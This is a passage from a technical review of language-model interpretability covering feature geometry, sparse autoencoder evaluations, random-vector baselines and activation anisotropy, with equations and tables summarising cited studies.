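The best-known examples of meaningful positions come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped the directions in sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their main axes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the correct order, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B.

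A circle in a plot could be a by-product that the model never uses, so Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions about adding days or months. They found evidence that the models compute with the circles. But such shapes seem uncommon. The team looked at about 2,000 groups in Mistral 7B, and only the days and months clearly stood out.

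Engels and colleagues kept near-orthogonality in their revised superposition hypothesis, in which a feature can occupy several dimensions and the subspaces of different features are nearly orthogonal. A random model could still describe how these subspaces lie relative to each other, but not the arrangement inside them.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a more widespread pattern in *The Geometry of Concepts*, also first released in 2024. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 autoencoder features were active within the same block of 256 tokens. They grouped the features by co-occurrence, without using their directions, and then tested whether features in the same group also lay close together. Features for code and mathematics, for example, occupied a different region from those for ordinary English.

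The independence assumption failed when tested directly. A classifier predicted a feature's group from its direction 74 standard deviations better than it could from random directions. In a separate test, groups based on co-occurrence agreed with groups based on cosine similarity 954 standard deviations more than they did after shuffling. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is.

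Some of the clustering may also come from the autoencoders. Engels and colleagues point out that the penalty on active features encourages an autoencoder to represent one two-dimensional feature with many neighbouring directions. Clustered autoencoder directions therefore don't always mean that the features the model uses are clustered.

### When overlap makes a reading more accurate

Li and colleagues did not explain why features that occur together lie close together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, propose that overlap between such features can reduce error. They used the same type of compress-and-reconstruct network as Elhage and colleagues. Its reading of feature i is

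f̂_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i), with the sum over all j other than i.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and b_i is a learned constant called a bias. The vectors don't need to have length 1, so a feature's own contribution to its reading can be less than its true strength.

In an example with two words and, for now, no bias or ReLU, both word vectors have a squared length of 0.8. If their dot product is 0, the output for a word that is present is 0.8 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.04. If their dot product is +0.2 and both words are present, each output is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and the error disappears. With the same dot product but only one word present, the output for that word is still 0.8, and the output for the absent word is 0.2 instead of 0.

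| Samples containing at least one of the words | Total squared error without overlap | Total squared error with overlap +0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both words present | 0.08 | 0 |
| Only one present | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Average if both are present in 80% of these samples | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| Average if both are present in 10% of these samples | 0.044 | 0.072 |

For two equally common words whose vectors have squared length s, setting the derivative of the average error to zero gives the best overlap:

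w_i · w_j = (1 − s) × P(j is present, given that i is present).

The best overlap is zero if the words never occur together, and it grows with the share of occurrences they have in common. It is also zero when s = 1, because each word's vector then gives the full reading, and any addition makes it too large. Without a bias, positive overlap helps only when the vectors are too short to give the full reading. Analyses that fix every length at 1 and read with plain dot products therefore rule out this benefit.

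Limited width and weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, both encourage short vectors. A network that reads each word from its own vector and filters out the rest as noise needs a squared length of about 1 per word, or 10,000 in total for 10,000 words. If the network instead projects the data onto the m main axes of variation, as in principal component analysis (PCA), the squared lengths add up to only m. If m is 1,000, the average word's own vector supplies a tenth of its reading, and its context has to supply the rest. When the data fit entirely within those m dimensions, the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖w_i‖²) f_i, exactly the part that the feature's own vector doesn't supply.

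### What happened with real text

Real text fits into fewer dimensions only approximately, so Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on word occurrences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common function words. Each sample pooled 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded only whether each word appeared. The training set contained about 1.6 million samples. This "bag-of-words" setup has realistic correlations, and its features are the words themselves, so the researchers did not need a sparse autoencoder to find them.

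With 200 dimensions, the learned word vectors formed clusters of related words. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The months formed a circle, as they do in a PCA of the text data itself, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. A linear decoder without a ReLU accounted for 98% of the variance in the month words (R² = 0.98), even though no two month vectors were orthogonal.

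"Beatles" was too rare to get a nearly independent direction. The network barely reconstructed it when it was the only word in the input, but reached an R² above 0.5 for it on real passages. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles", the other words made its reconstruction more accurate. If random vectors of the same lengths replaced the learned ones, the contribution from the context would average zero, and most of the word's reconstructed value would be lost.

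The ReLU and a negative bias suppress the false signal for the band when a passage mentions its members but not the band. In the two-word example, if the squared length is raised to 1, the overlap stays at 0.2 and the bias is −0.2, a word that appears with its partner has a readout of 1, and an absent word whose partner is present has a readout of 0. However, a word that appears alone has a readout of only 0.8. Prieto and colleagues observed a much larger drop for "Christmas", which had a readout of only 0.2 on its own, with the rest coming from words such as "December".

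Even with helpful overlap, the network still needed to filter out noise. With 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5 for accurate recovery, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed the non-linear step. The remaining 5,405 presumably missed the threshold with either decoder. Words with an R² below 0.3 still landed in sensible clusters, so a feature can have a meaningful position even if the network hasn't stored it accurately.

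In an artificial test with 12 features correlated in a circle, the network arranged the feature directions in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, as happens with uncorrelated features. With twelve, it gave every feature its own perpendicular direction. The advantage of overlap therefore depends on how much the network must compress its input.

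It is unclear how far these results carry over to language models. Each sample covers a long passage, and Prieto and colleagues found that longer passages strengthen the shared structure. A transformer's activation belongs to a single token, although attention adds information from the context. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words seen so far, which is closer to the autoencoder's task than to next-word prediction.

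### From word statistics to shapes

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circles mathematically. They begin with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn the main eigenvectors of a matrix that records how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts. Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of the month matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. The slowest wave gives month k the coordinates

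(cos 2πk/12, sin 2πk/12),

which trace a circle. Faster waves add ripples to it. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, one parameter, the rate of the fall, determines the size of every wave. The predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of large language models.

Karkada and colleagues then removed every sentence that mentioned two months. The months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate width, because the time of year also affects many other words, and each month co-occurs with those words in its own pattern. The months' positions thus depend on a large part of the vocabulary. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and uses it to reproduce a spherical arrangement of celestial objects found in language models.

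This work supplies the rule that the fallback lacked, at least for concepts with a simple symmetry. A few facts about word statistics predict these concepts' positions, without a table of 500 billion numbers. The work also exposes a tension in the early theory of word vectors. RAND-WALK used isotropic vectors to derive that dot products track pointwise mutual information. Words that occur together more often than chance would then have larger dot products, which contradicts the independence assumption behind the usual interference calculation.

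Some shapes come from the task rather than from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small network to give the compass direction between pairs of US cities, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe placed held-out cities on it with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the two map coordinates of each city's vector reduced the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing just those coordinates reduced it to 22.4%. A random-vector model that matched all the correlations in the data would not reproduce this map.

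### Overlaps that recur across models

Overlaps between features that seem unrelated are the best candidates for random placement. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared such overlaps in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, using autoencoders with 32,768 features each. They found 459,229 pairs of features whose directions had a cosine above 0.4 but whose written descriptions had little in common, and for which the other model had a similar overlapping pair. One recurring combination was places and programming-language data types.

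Independent random placement predicts neither these large overlaps nor their agreement across models. A cosine of 0.4 is 11 standard deviations from zero in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions and 9 in Pythia-70M's 512, so random dictionaries of this size would almost certainly contain no such pair. Even if each model had some large overlaps for separate reasons, independent placement would not explain why they involve the same concepts. A shared cause, such as similar training text, would explain the agreement.

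The number of shared pairs is hard to interpret without knowing how many would match if the overlaps were shuffled within each model. The count could be high partly because the matching relies on similarity between descriptions, and one pair can resemble many others.

Some of these pairs may be related after all. Two language models checked the pairs for hidden connections, and at least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7% of them. Gong and colleagues also showed a judge 3,800 of the strongly overlapping pairs, each next to a weakly overlapping pair with equally dissimilar descriptions. The judge picked the strongly overlapping pair as more related 64.3% of the time, against 50% by chance. So the overlaps partly reflect relationships not captured by the descriptions, but most of them remain unexplained.

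### Whether average results survive

Defenders of random directions can accept that these structures exist but argue that they involve too few features, or too few pairs, to affect an average. This is supported by a calculation with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, divided into clusters of about twelve, where the cosine is 0.5 within each cluster and overlaps are random elsewhere. A feature's 11 large overlaps have squares that sum to 2.75, compared with about 244 for the rest. The clusters therefore raise the average squared overlap by only about 1%, even though every feature belongs to one.

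Gong and colleagues' measurements partly fit this picture. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5% of the overlaps were below 0.1, and most features had no close neighbours. But about 98% of overlaps between random directions in 512 dimensions would be below 0.1, so more than a few pairs depart from randomness.

The more serious problem with the reply is that interference depends on which features are active together. Writing c_j for the overlap between feature j and the feature being read, the mean squared interference is

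Σ_j Σ_l c_j c_l E[f_j f_l],

where E denotes the average over inputs. With independent random directions, the terms in which j and l differ average to zero, which leaves the earlier k/d. In the clustered example, five active neighbours would add 2.5 to a reading, while 100 unrelated features typically cause an error of 0.16. This is a milder version of the earlier case in which the active features were chosen for their overlaps. The average-case bounds survive if members of a cluster are rarely active on the same token, as is probably true of the days of the week. They are less likely to survive for features of a shared topic.

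In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study when a network of the kind Prieto and colleagues used can identify exactly which of n features are active. If each feature is active independently of the others, the directions don't have to be random. The network can handle on the order of d/log n active features as long as the directions have small overlaps and use all dimensions about equally. Vompa's theorem instead assumes random directions and allows arbitrary correlations between features. Either kind of randomness is enough for a favourable bound, but a trained model may have neither. For guarantees that cover every possible active set, Ivanitskiy and colleagues' limit falls to the order of √(d/log n) with Gaussian directions. Ignoring constants, that is about 17 active features instead of 300 for a million features at d = 4,096.

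Given this reply, results about averages over all pairs still hold, such as the approximate 1/d trend in squared overlap that Liu and colleagues measured. The usual interference estimate also holds for features whose overlaps are unrelated to which other features are active. Garg and colleagues' lower bound on width holds for every arrangement, so it does not depend on this reply.

This reply does not defend guarantees based on the largest overlap in the whole dictionary. At a tolerance of 0.5, a single pair with a cosine of 0.4 limits the kμ bound to one active feature, however well the other features are spread. Vompa's estimate is still not justified for features whose neighbours tend to be active with them, and the earlier doubt about Hänni and colleagues' multi-layer theorem remains. The reply also does not address which features interfere or how a model uses their positions, including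 in geometric memory, where the arrangement of embeddings stores relations between facts. Synthetic activations built from a real autoencoder's directions would keep the learned overlaps, but the simulation would still have to reproduce which features are active together.

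## The case for using random vectors only as a baseline

The first two views disagree about how accurately a random-vector model describes a transformer. On the third view, the model can be useful even if it is inaccurate, because it shows what a measurement would give if training had not arranged the vectors. The comparison of Gong and colleagues' overlaps with those of random directions was an example of this use.

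A baseline has to lack the one thing a researcher claims to have found and match the real case in everything else that could affect the measurement. It doesn't have to resemble a transformer in other ways. Even so, the matching is hard to do, as two studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) illustrate.

### Interpretable features in an untrained network

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether a person could state what its features mean. A dictionary can hold hundreds of thousands of features, so they automate the test. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active in other passages. Many researchers have taken high scores on this test as a sign that the SAE found concepts the network had learned.

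Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with Gaussian noise in place of every weight, where the noise had the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix;
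- the same, but with the trained embeddings and unembeddings left in place;
- the model as it stood before its first training step;
- the trained model with fresh Gaussian noise as the embedding at every token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice.

Each SAE had a dictionary 64 times as large as the model's width and used 32 features at a time. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each feature, then judge whether marked passages fit the explanation. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

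In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained model and the randomised models overlapped, while the version with fresh noise at every token stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality followed a similar pattern. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider in the smallest models. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million did not change these results.

The trained and randomised models had quite different features. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in the randomised models most features responded to only one token or a few. At layer 20 of the fully randomised 6.9B model, one feature responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its explanation described it as nouns for people or entities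 with authority over something. In the trained model, a feature at layer 8 responded to words such as "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

It is less strange than it first seems that an untrained network has explicable features. A fully randomised transformer is itself a random-vector model, run on real text. Every token has a random vector, and it gets the same one each time it appears. Heap and colleagues show why later random layers need not destroy this structure. Suppose that the input is x = Dz + noise, where z holds the strengths of a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

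Wx = (WD)z + W · noise.

The strengths z are unchanged and still sparse. Only the directions change, from the columns of D to those of WD, so an SAE can still find them. In a small experiment with non-linear layers, random networks also seemed to create some sparsity, even from Gaussian inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving the input's sparsity or creating new sparsity matters more in transformers.

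The study shows only that a high average score is not enough to establish that an SAE has found something the network learned, because similar scores occur when the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues say this does not rule out SAEs finding more in trained models. Their data suggest that SAEs do, since only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still scored well.

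### Dictionaries of random directions

An SAE's encoder computes how strongly each dictionary feature is active, and its decoder holds the features' directions and adds them up to rebuild the activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead.

They first tested the SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a sum of about 20 active features, out of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally frequent, one of four SAE designs, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three reproduced about two thirds of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK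 recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

This random-vector model doesn't need to be realistic to prove that reconstruction can be good even when the features are wrong, because a single example is enough. However, the artificial data offer little guidance on how often this happens with real activations.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on real activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a model of width 2,304, using 500 million tokens of web text. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds. In the first, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, each direction could move only if its cosine with its starting value stayed at or above 0.8. In the third, the encoder stayed random and training adjusted only the decoder and the activation thresholds.

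The scores below are for the BatchTopK design with about 160 active features per token. "Matched" means the random directions were drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance as real activations. Sparse probing takes the one SAE feature that best predicts a concept, such as the language of a text, and measures its accuracy. Causal editing swaps feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about the city.

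| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder frozen, uniform directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Decoder frozen, matched directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept within cosine 0.8 of its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder frozen, uniform directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Encoder frozen, matched directions | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

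The abstract reports that random baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against the SAEs' 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline reaches both scores.

The match on editing depends on the partly frozen decoder, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting direction r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is a perpendicular direction that training can choose freely. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions at this width have a typical cosine of 0.02, so training can align a direction with a feature far more closely than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature, which rules out close alignment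 but still allows a useful partial alignment. When they raised the minimum cosine to the starting direction to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68, and with the decoder fully frozen it was 0.56.

The baseline for the editing score is also above zero. The score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit with no effect fails the first test and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. Relative to that baseline, the fully trained SAE gains 0.22 and the frozen decoders only about 0.06. In layer 19 of the same model, every fully frozen version scored 0.49 and the trained SAE 0.51, probably because none of the edits did much.

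The probing result holds up better under this scrutiny. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the best frozen decoder scores 0.19 above it. But a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, and probing uses the encoder's output, so the random encoder is the stricter comparison. Its gain over guessing is 0.14. Part of that gain comes from choosing the best of 73,728 candidates. Among that many random directions, the best has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given concept direction, more than four times the typical size.

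A partly frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability and a trained one scored 0.90, but only about 30% of the features with a random encoder scored above 0.7. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons, and they were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each version had three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that two versions perform equally well.

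The study shows that SAEs can score respectably on these benchmarks with little or no learning of directions, most clearly for probing. Korznikov and colleagues call it a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train the frozen versions alongside it and report the gap on each metric separately.

### Replies from defenders of SAEs

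Defenders mostly accept the results and dispute how much follows from them. According to a reply in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers considered the work on untrained networks valid but thought that the scoring procedure partly explained its results. This is plausible, since a feature that always responds to one token is about the easiest kind to explain, and a detector for "Stark" counts as much in an average over features as a feature for an abstract topic.

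Untrained networks have also done worse in other settings. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues, who found that the same kind of score separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is different because many of its concepts are already tied to rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork needn't be rare or tied to any one symbol.

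The more direct reply is to show that changing particular features has the predicted effect on the model. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) looked for SAE features that represent the plural in Pythia-70M. When they removed these features from a plural subject, the model switched to singular verbs, and when they added them to a singular subject, it switched to plural ones. The second result is stronger evidence, because a crude disturbance might erase the noun's number and leave the model with the singular as its default, but would be unlikely to produce the plural. They obtained similar results with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also found features on plural nouns that had no effect on the verb, so a feature's correlation with a concept did not establish its role.

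*Steering LLMs?* (2026) defends SAEs as a practical tool. In an earlier benchmark, SAEs were worse than simple methods at steering a model's output. With better selection and labelling of features, they matched LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. This answers the complaint that SAEs are not useful, but a comparison with other steering methods doesn't show whether a random dictionary would have done as well.

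### Five baselines, from least structure to most

There are several kinds of random baseline, and the choice among them can decide the result. In the table above, a frozen decoder's explained variance rose from 0.43 to 0.57 when its directions were given the covariance of real activations, although neither version learned its directions.

**Uniform random directions** match real activations only in their number of dimensions. They test whether almost any direction would give the reported result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used them to check probes that distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations. The trained probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, so random directions would average 0.5 even if most of them separated the two groups well.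 The narrow spread around 0.5 over ten draws is the evidence that most do not.

Uniformly random directions are often too weak a baseline. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, point out that such a direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the region that activations occupy. If activations varied within only 100 of 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector would have about 2.4% (100/4,096) of its squared length in those 100 dimensions, which is a component of length 0.16. Moving an activation along that vector would therefore change it in those dimensions by about a sixth as much as an equal move along a direction that lies within them.

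**A matched Gaussian** fixes this by drawing directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real activations, so that most of them point where activations vary. It controls for the possibility that any typical direction would have the same effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) used such directions to check whether an intervention on a model's internal state changed its answer for the claimed reason. A matched Gaussian has none of the clusters or sparse features that real activations may contain, and its resemblance to them in other respects has to be tested separately. It also isn't always a harder baseline to beat than uniform directions. In the table, a frozen encoder did much worse with matched directions than with uniform ones.

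**Shuffling labels** keeps the activations unchanged but breaks their link to what the researcher wants to predict. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) used this to check a linear probe that reads a model's estimate of a hidden state. It paired each activation with the estimate from another example, retrained the probe on these wrong pairs and tested it on correct ones. This controls for a probe flexible enough to fit any target. A plain shuffle does not rule out other explanations, such as a probe that recognises common words. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) therefore shuffled labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and vector length. Its 20 shuffles per category limit the strength of the evidence, because the real result can at best rank first out of 21. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if the labels meant nothing, therefore cannot fall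 below 1/21, or about 0.048.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested a linear probe that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Llama-2-7B's activations with an R² of 0.88. Barenholtz suspected that much of this came from word associations, which older static word vectors also contain. Removing the part of the activations that a linear map could predict from static vectors took out at most a third of their variance, but reduced the R² to between 0.27 and 0.39. There were two baselines, one that removed the same share of variance along random directions and one that repeated the original removal with static vectors shuffled between places. Both had almost no effect on the R².

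These two checks ruled out the amount of variance removed and the removal procedure itself as causes of the drop, but they could not show what the static vectors and the activations had in common. To find out, Barenholtz removed everything linearly predictable from a place's country, and the R² fell to 0.01 or less. Much of the apparent map was therefore information about which country each place is in.

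**Directions from a learned dictionary** keep the arrangement that training produced and randomise only the choice of feature. They control for the possibility that any learned direction would have the same effect. Lee and colleagues trained three language models to memorise personal information from synthetic medical notes, then tested SAE features that supposedly hold that information. For each model, layer and type of information, they selected the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the memorised text and compared it with random directions of the same size.

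Seventeen of 36 cases looked successful when judged by probability alone, but only one also passed a test based on the ranking of the memorised tokens and had at least five times the effect of uniform random directions on both measures. In layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B, the feature selected for names easily beat the uniform directions, but 14 of 20 other directions from the same SAE had a larger effect, even though the researchers had chosen the feature for this effect. The one case that met all these criteria, names at layer 16 of the same model, beat all 20 other SAE directions. This result helps defenders of SAEs because it shows that a feature can pass a strict test.

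**An untrained network run on real text** keeps the text, the architecture and, in some versions, the scale of the weights or the trained embeddings. It controls for anything that these produce without training. Its directions are random, so in that respect it has less real structure than a learned dictionary, and the order of the five is only rough. It also doesn't work with every metric. A common test of an SAE measures how much worse the language model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations, but an untrained network already predicts text too badly for that comparison to be meaningful.

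### Checking an assumption and checking a conclusion

In a theorem about random vectors, a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. Researchers can test either the assumptions or the conclusion against a real model, and the two tests are easy to confuse.

A theorem's conclusion can still hold when its assumptions fail, because weaker assumptions may also guarantee it. In Garg and colleagues' proof, for example, small overlaps are enough. Showing that activations aren't random therefore removes one reason to believe the conclusion, but refuting it requires measuring directly whether it holds.

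Confirming a prediction of a random-vector model does not show that the real vectors are random. For example, the 1/d trend that Liu and colleagues measured is also consistent with many non-random arrangements. Similarly, random concepts can look orthogonal after whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the vectors equal variance in every direction.

A confirmed conclusion is weaker evidence for an assumption the more often it would occur if the assumption were false. Suppose 90% of SAEs that find learned concepts get a high interpretability score, and 85% of the others do too. A high score then multiplies the odds that an SAE has found learned concepts by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. If only 10% of the others scored high, it would multiply the odds by nine. The baseline scores from untrained networks matter because they show how often an SAE scores high when it hasn't found learned concepts.

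A failed conclusion is more decisive because it means at least one of the assumptions is false, though we can't tell which from the failure alone. If interference in a real model were far above √(k/d), the directions could be crowded together, or features with overlapping directions could tend to be active at the same time.

### Averages and extremes

Some conclusions depend on the average overlap and others on the largest. We can learn little about the largest overlap by testing the average, as the earlier example of clustered features showed.

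A small sample of pairs has the same weakness. Suppose that a researcher draws 1,000 pairs of features at random and finds no cosine above 0.3. If a share p of all pairs had such a cosine, the chance of missing them all would be

(1 − p)^1000,

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. With 95% confidence, then, up to about 0.3% of pairs may still have a large cosine. In a dictionary of a million features, that is about 3,000 close neighbours for the average feature. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost certainly have none, so the sample cannot tell a random dictionary from a very crowded one.

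The random model could underestimate even the average interference. If each of the 3,000 neighbours had a cosine of 0.3, they would add 270 to the sum of squared cosines, which is about 244 for a million random directions. The mean squared interference would then be more than twice the random estimate, even if which features are active did not depend on how much they overlap.

The researcher can learn much more by sampling 1,000 features than by sampling 1,000 pairs. Comparing each of 1,000 randomly chosen features with all the others takes about a billion cosines, which a single graphics processor can compute quickly. If none has a close neighbour, the same formula, applied to features instead of pairs, shows that at most about 0.3% of the features in the dictionary have one. The largest overlap is still unknown, however, and a bound such as kμ needs the maximum over all 500 billion pairs.

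## Whether real activations point evenly in all directions

In the middle layers of many current language models, two randomly chosen activations have an average cosine above 0.85. The average for random vectors is 0, so even the average overlap is wrong in random-vector models that treat activations, as well as feature directions, as random.

Activations can point unevenly because they all share one large component or because they vary along only a few directions. Subtracting the mean can bring the cosines between activations back near zero in the first case, but it doesn't help in the second.

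### How to measure evenness

The most common measure is the average cosine between random pairs of activations. For vectors of length 1, it equals the squared length of their mean vector, so it measures how strongly they point in a shared direction. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also uses a mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the mean vector divided by the vectors' average length. If all the vectors are equally long, this ratio is the square root of the average cosine, so an average cosine of 0.85 corresponds to a ratio of 0.92.

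Other measures subtract the mean first and describe the remaining spread. They start from the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_d are the variances along the main axes of the data. The share of variance in the top direction is the largest eigenvalue divided by their sum. The effective dimension, or participation ratio, is

(tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²) = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)²/(λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

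The effective dimension equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when only one direction varies. If the top direction has a share p of the variance, the effective dimension is between 1/p and 1/p².

The effective dimension determines the typical cosine. Take two independent vectors x and y with mean zero and covariance Σ, written in the coordinates of the main axes. As in the derivation of 1/√d, squaring their dot product and averaging removes the cross terms, here because different coordinates are uncorrelated. That leaves λ₁² + … + λ_d², which is tr(Σ²). The average squared length of each vector is tr Σ. If the lengths do not vary much, the average squared cosine is therefore about tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)², and

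typical cosine ≈ 1/√(effective dimension).

With an effective dimension of 100, the typical cosine between two vectors is 0.1, even when d = 4,096. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) also expresses the effective dimension as a ratio between the dot products of vectors with themselves and with each other.

Average cosine and effective dimension can disagree completely, because adding the same vector to every activation changes the average cosine but not the effective dimension. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) therefore describes effective dimension, computed on centred vectors, as a measure of the shape of the spread. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) makes the same point about IsoScore, a popular alternative to average cosine. The formula for IsoScore simplifies to (effective dimension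 − 1)/(d − 1), so it is effective dimension on a different scale.

### A few dominant coordinates

In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh defined anisotropy as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly sampled words and measured it in several language models. In the last layer of GPT-2, the vectors of almost any two words pointed in nearly the same direction. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel asked which coordinates were responsible. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they averaged each coordinate's term over 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia tokens.

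A few coordinates produced nearly all of the effect. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of the average cosine of 0.885. In one layer of XLNet, another early transformer, a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of an average cosine of 0.98. The older word2vec and GloVe vectors had average cosines of about 0.1 and no dominant coordinate.

The dominant coordinates also varied from token to token, so they could change the order of the cosines instead of raising them all equally. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed just the top coordinate in XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. They recommend standardising every coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This made cosines agree better with human judgements of word similarity.

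### Measurements on recent models

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) made the largest recent comparison in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They ran sentences in ten languages through 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters and measured the cosine similarity of 5,000 random pairs of activations at each layer. The average rose quickly in the early layers, stayed high through the middle and usually fell sharply in the last two layers. They report that it exceeded 0.85 at mid-depth in every model, although it dipped to 0.57 partway through XGLM-4.5B. It reached at least 0.99 in some layers of OPT and Qwen3.

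They also counted how many main axes, or principal components, it takes to cover 98% of the variance. The table gives both measures at one layer of each model, chosen for how much the model's languages share there.

| Model | Width | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 |
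| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine, but OPT's activations vary along thousands of directions, while Qwen3's vary almost entirely along one or two (the procedure always keeps at least two components, so it can't distinguish one from two). OPT's high count does not guarantee a high effective dimension. If one direction held half the variance and the other 4,095 shared the rest equally, it would take over 3,900 components to cover 98% of the variance, but the effective dimension would be 4.

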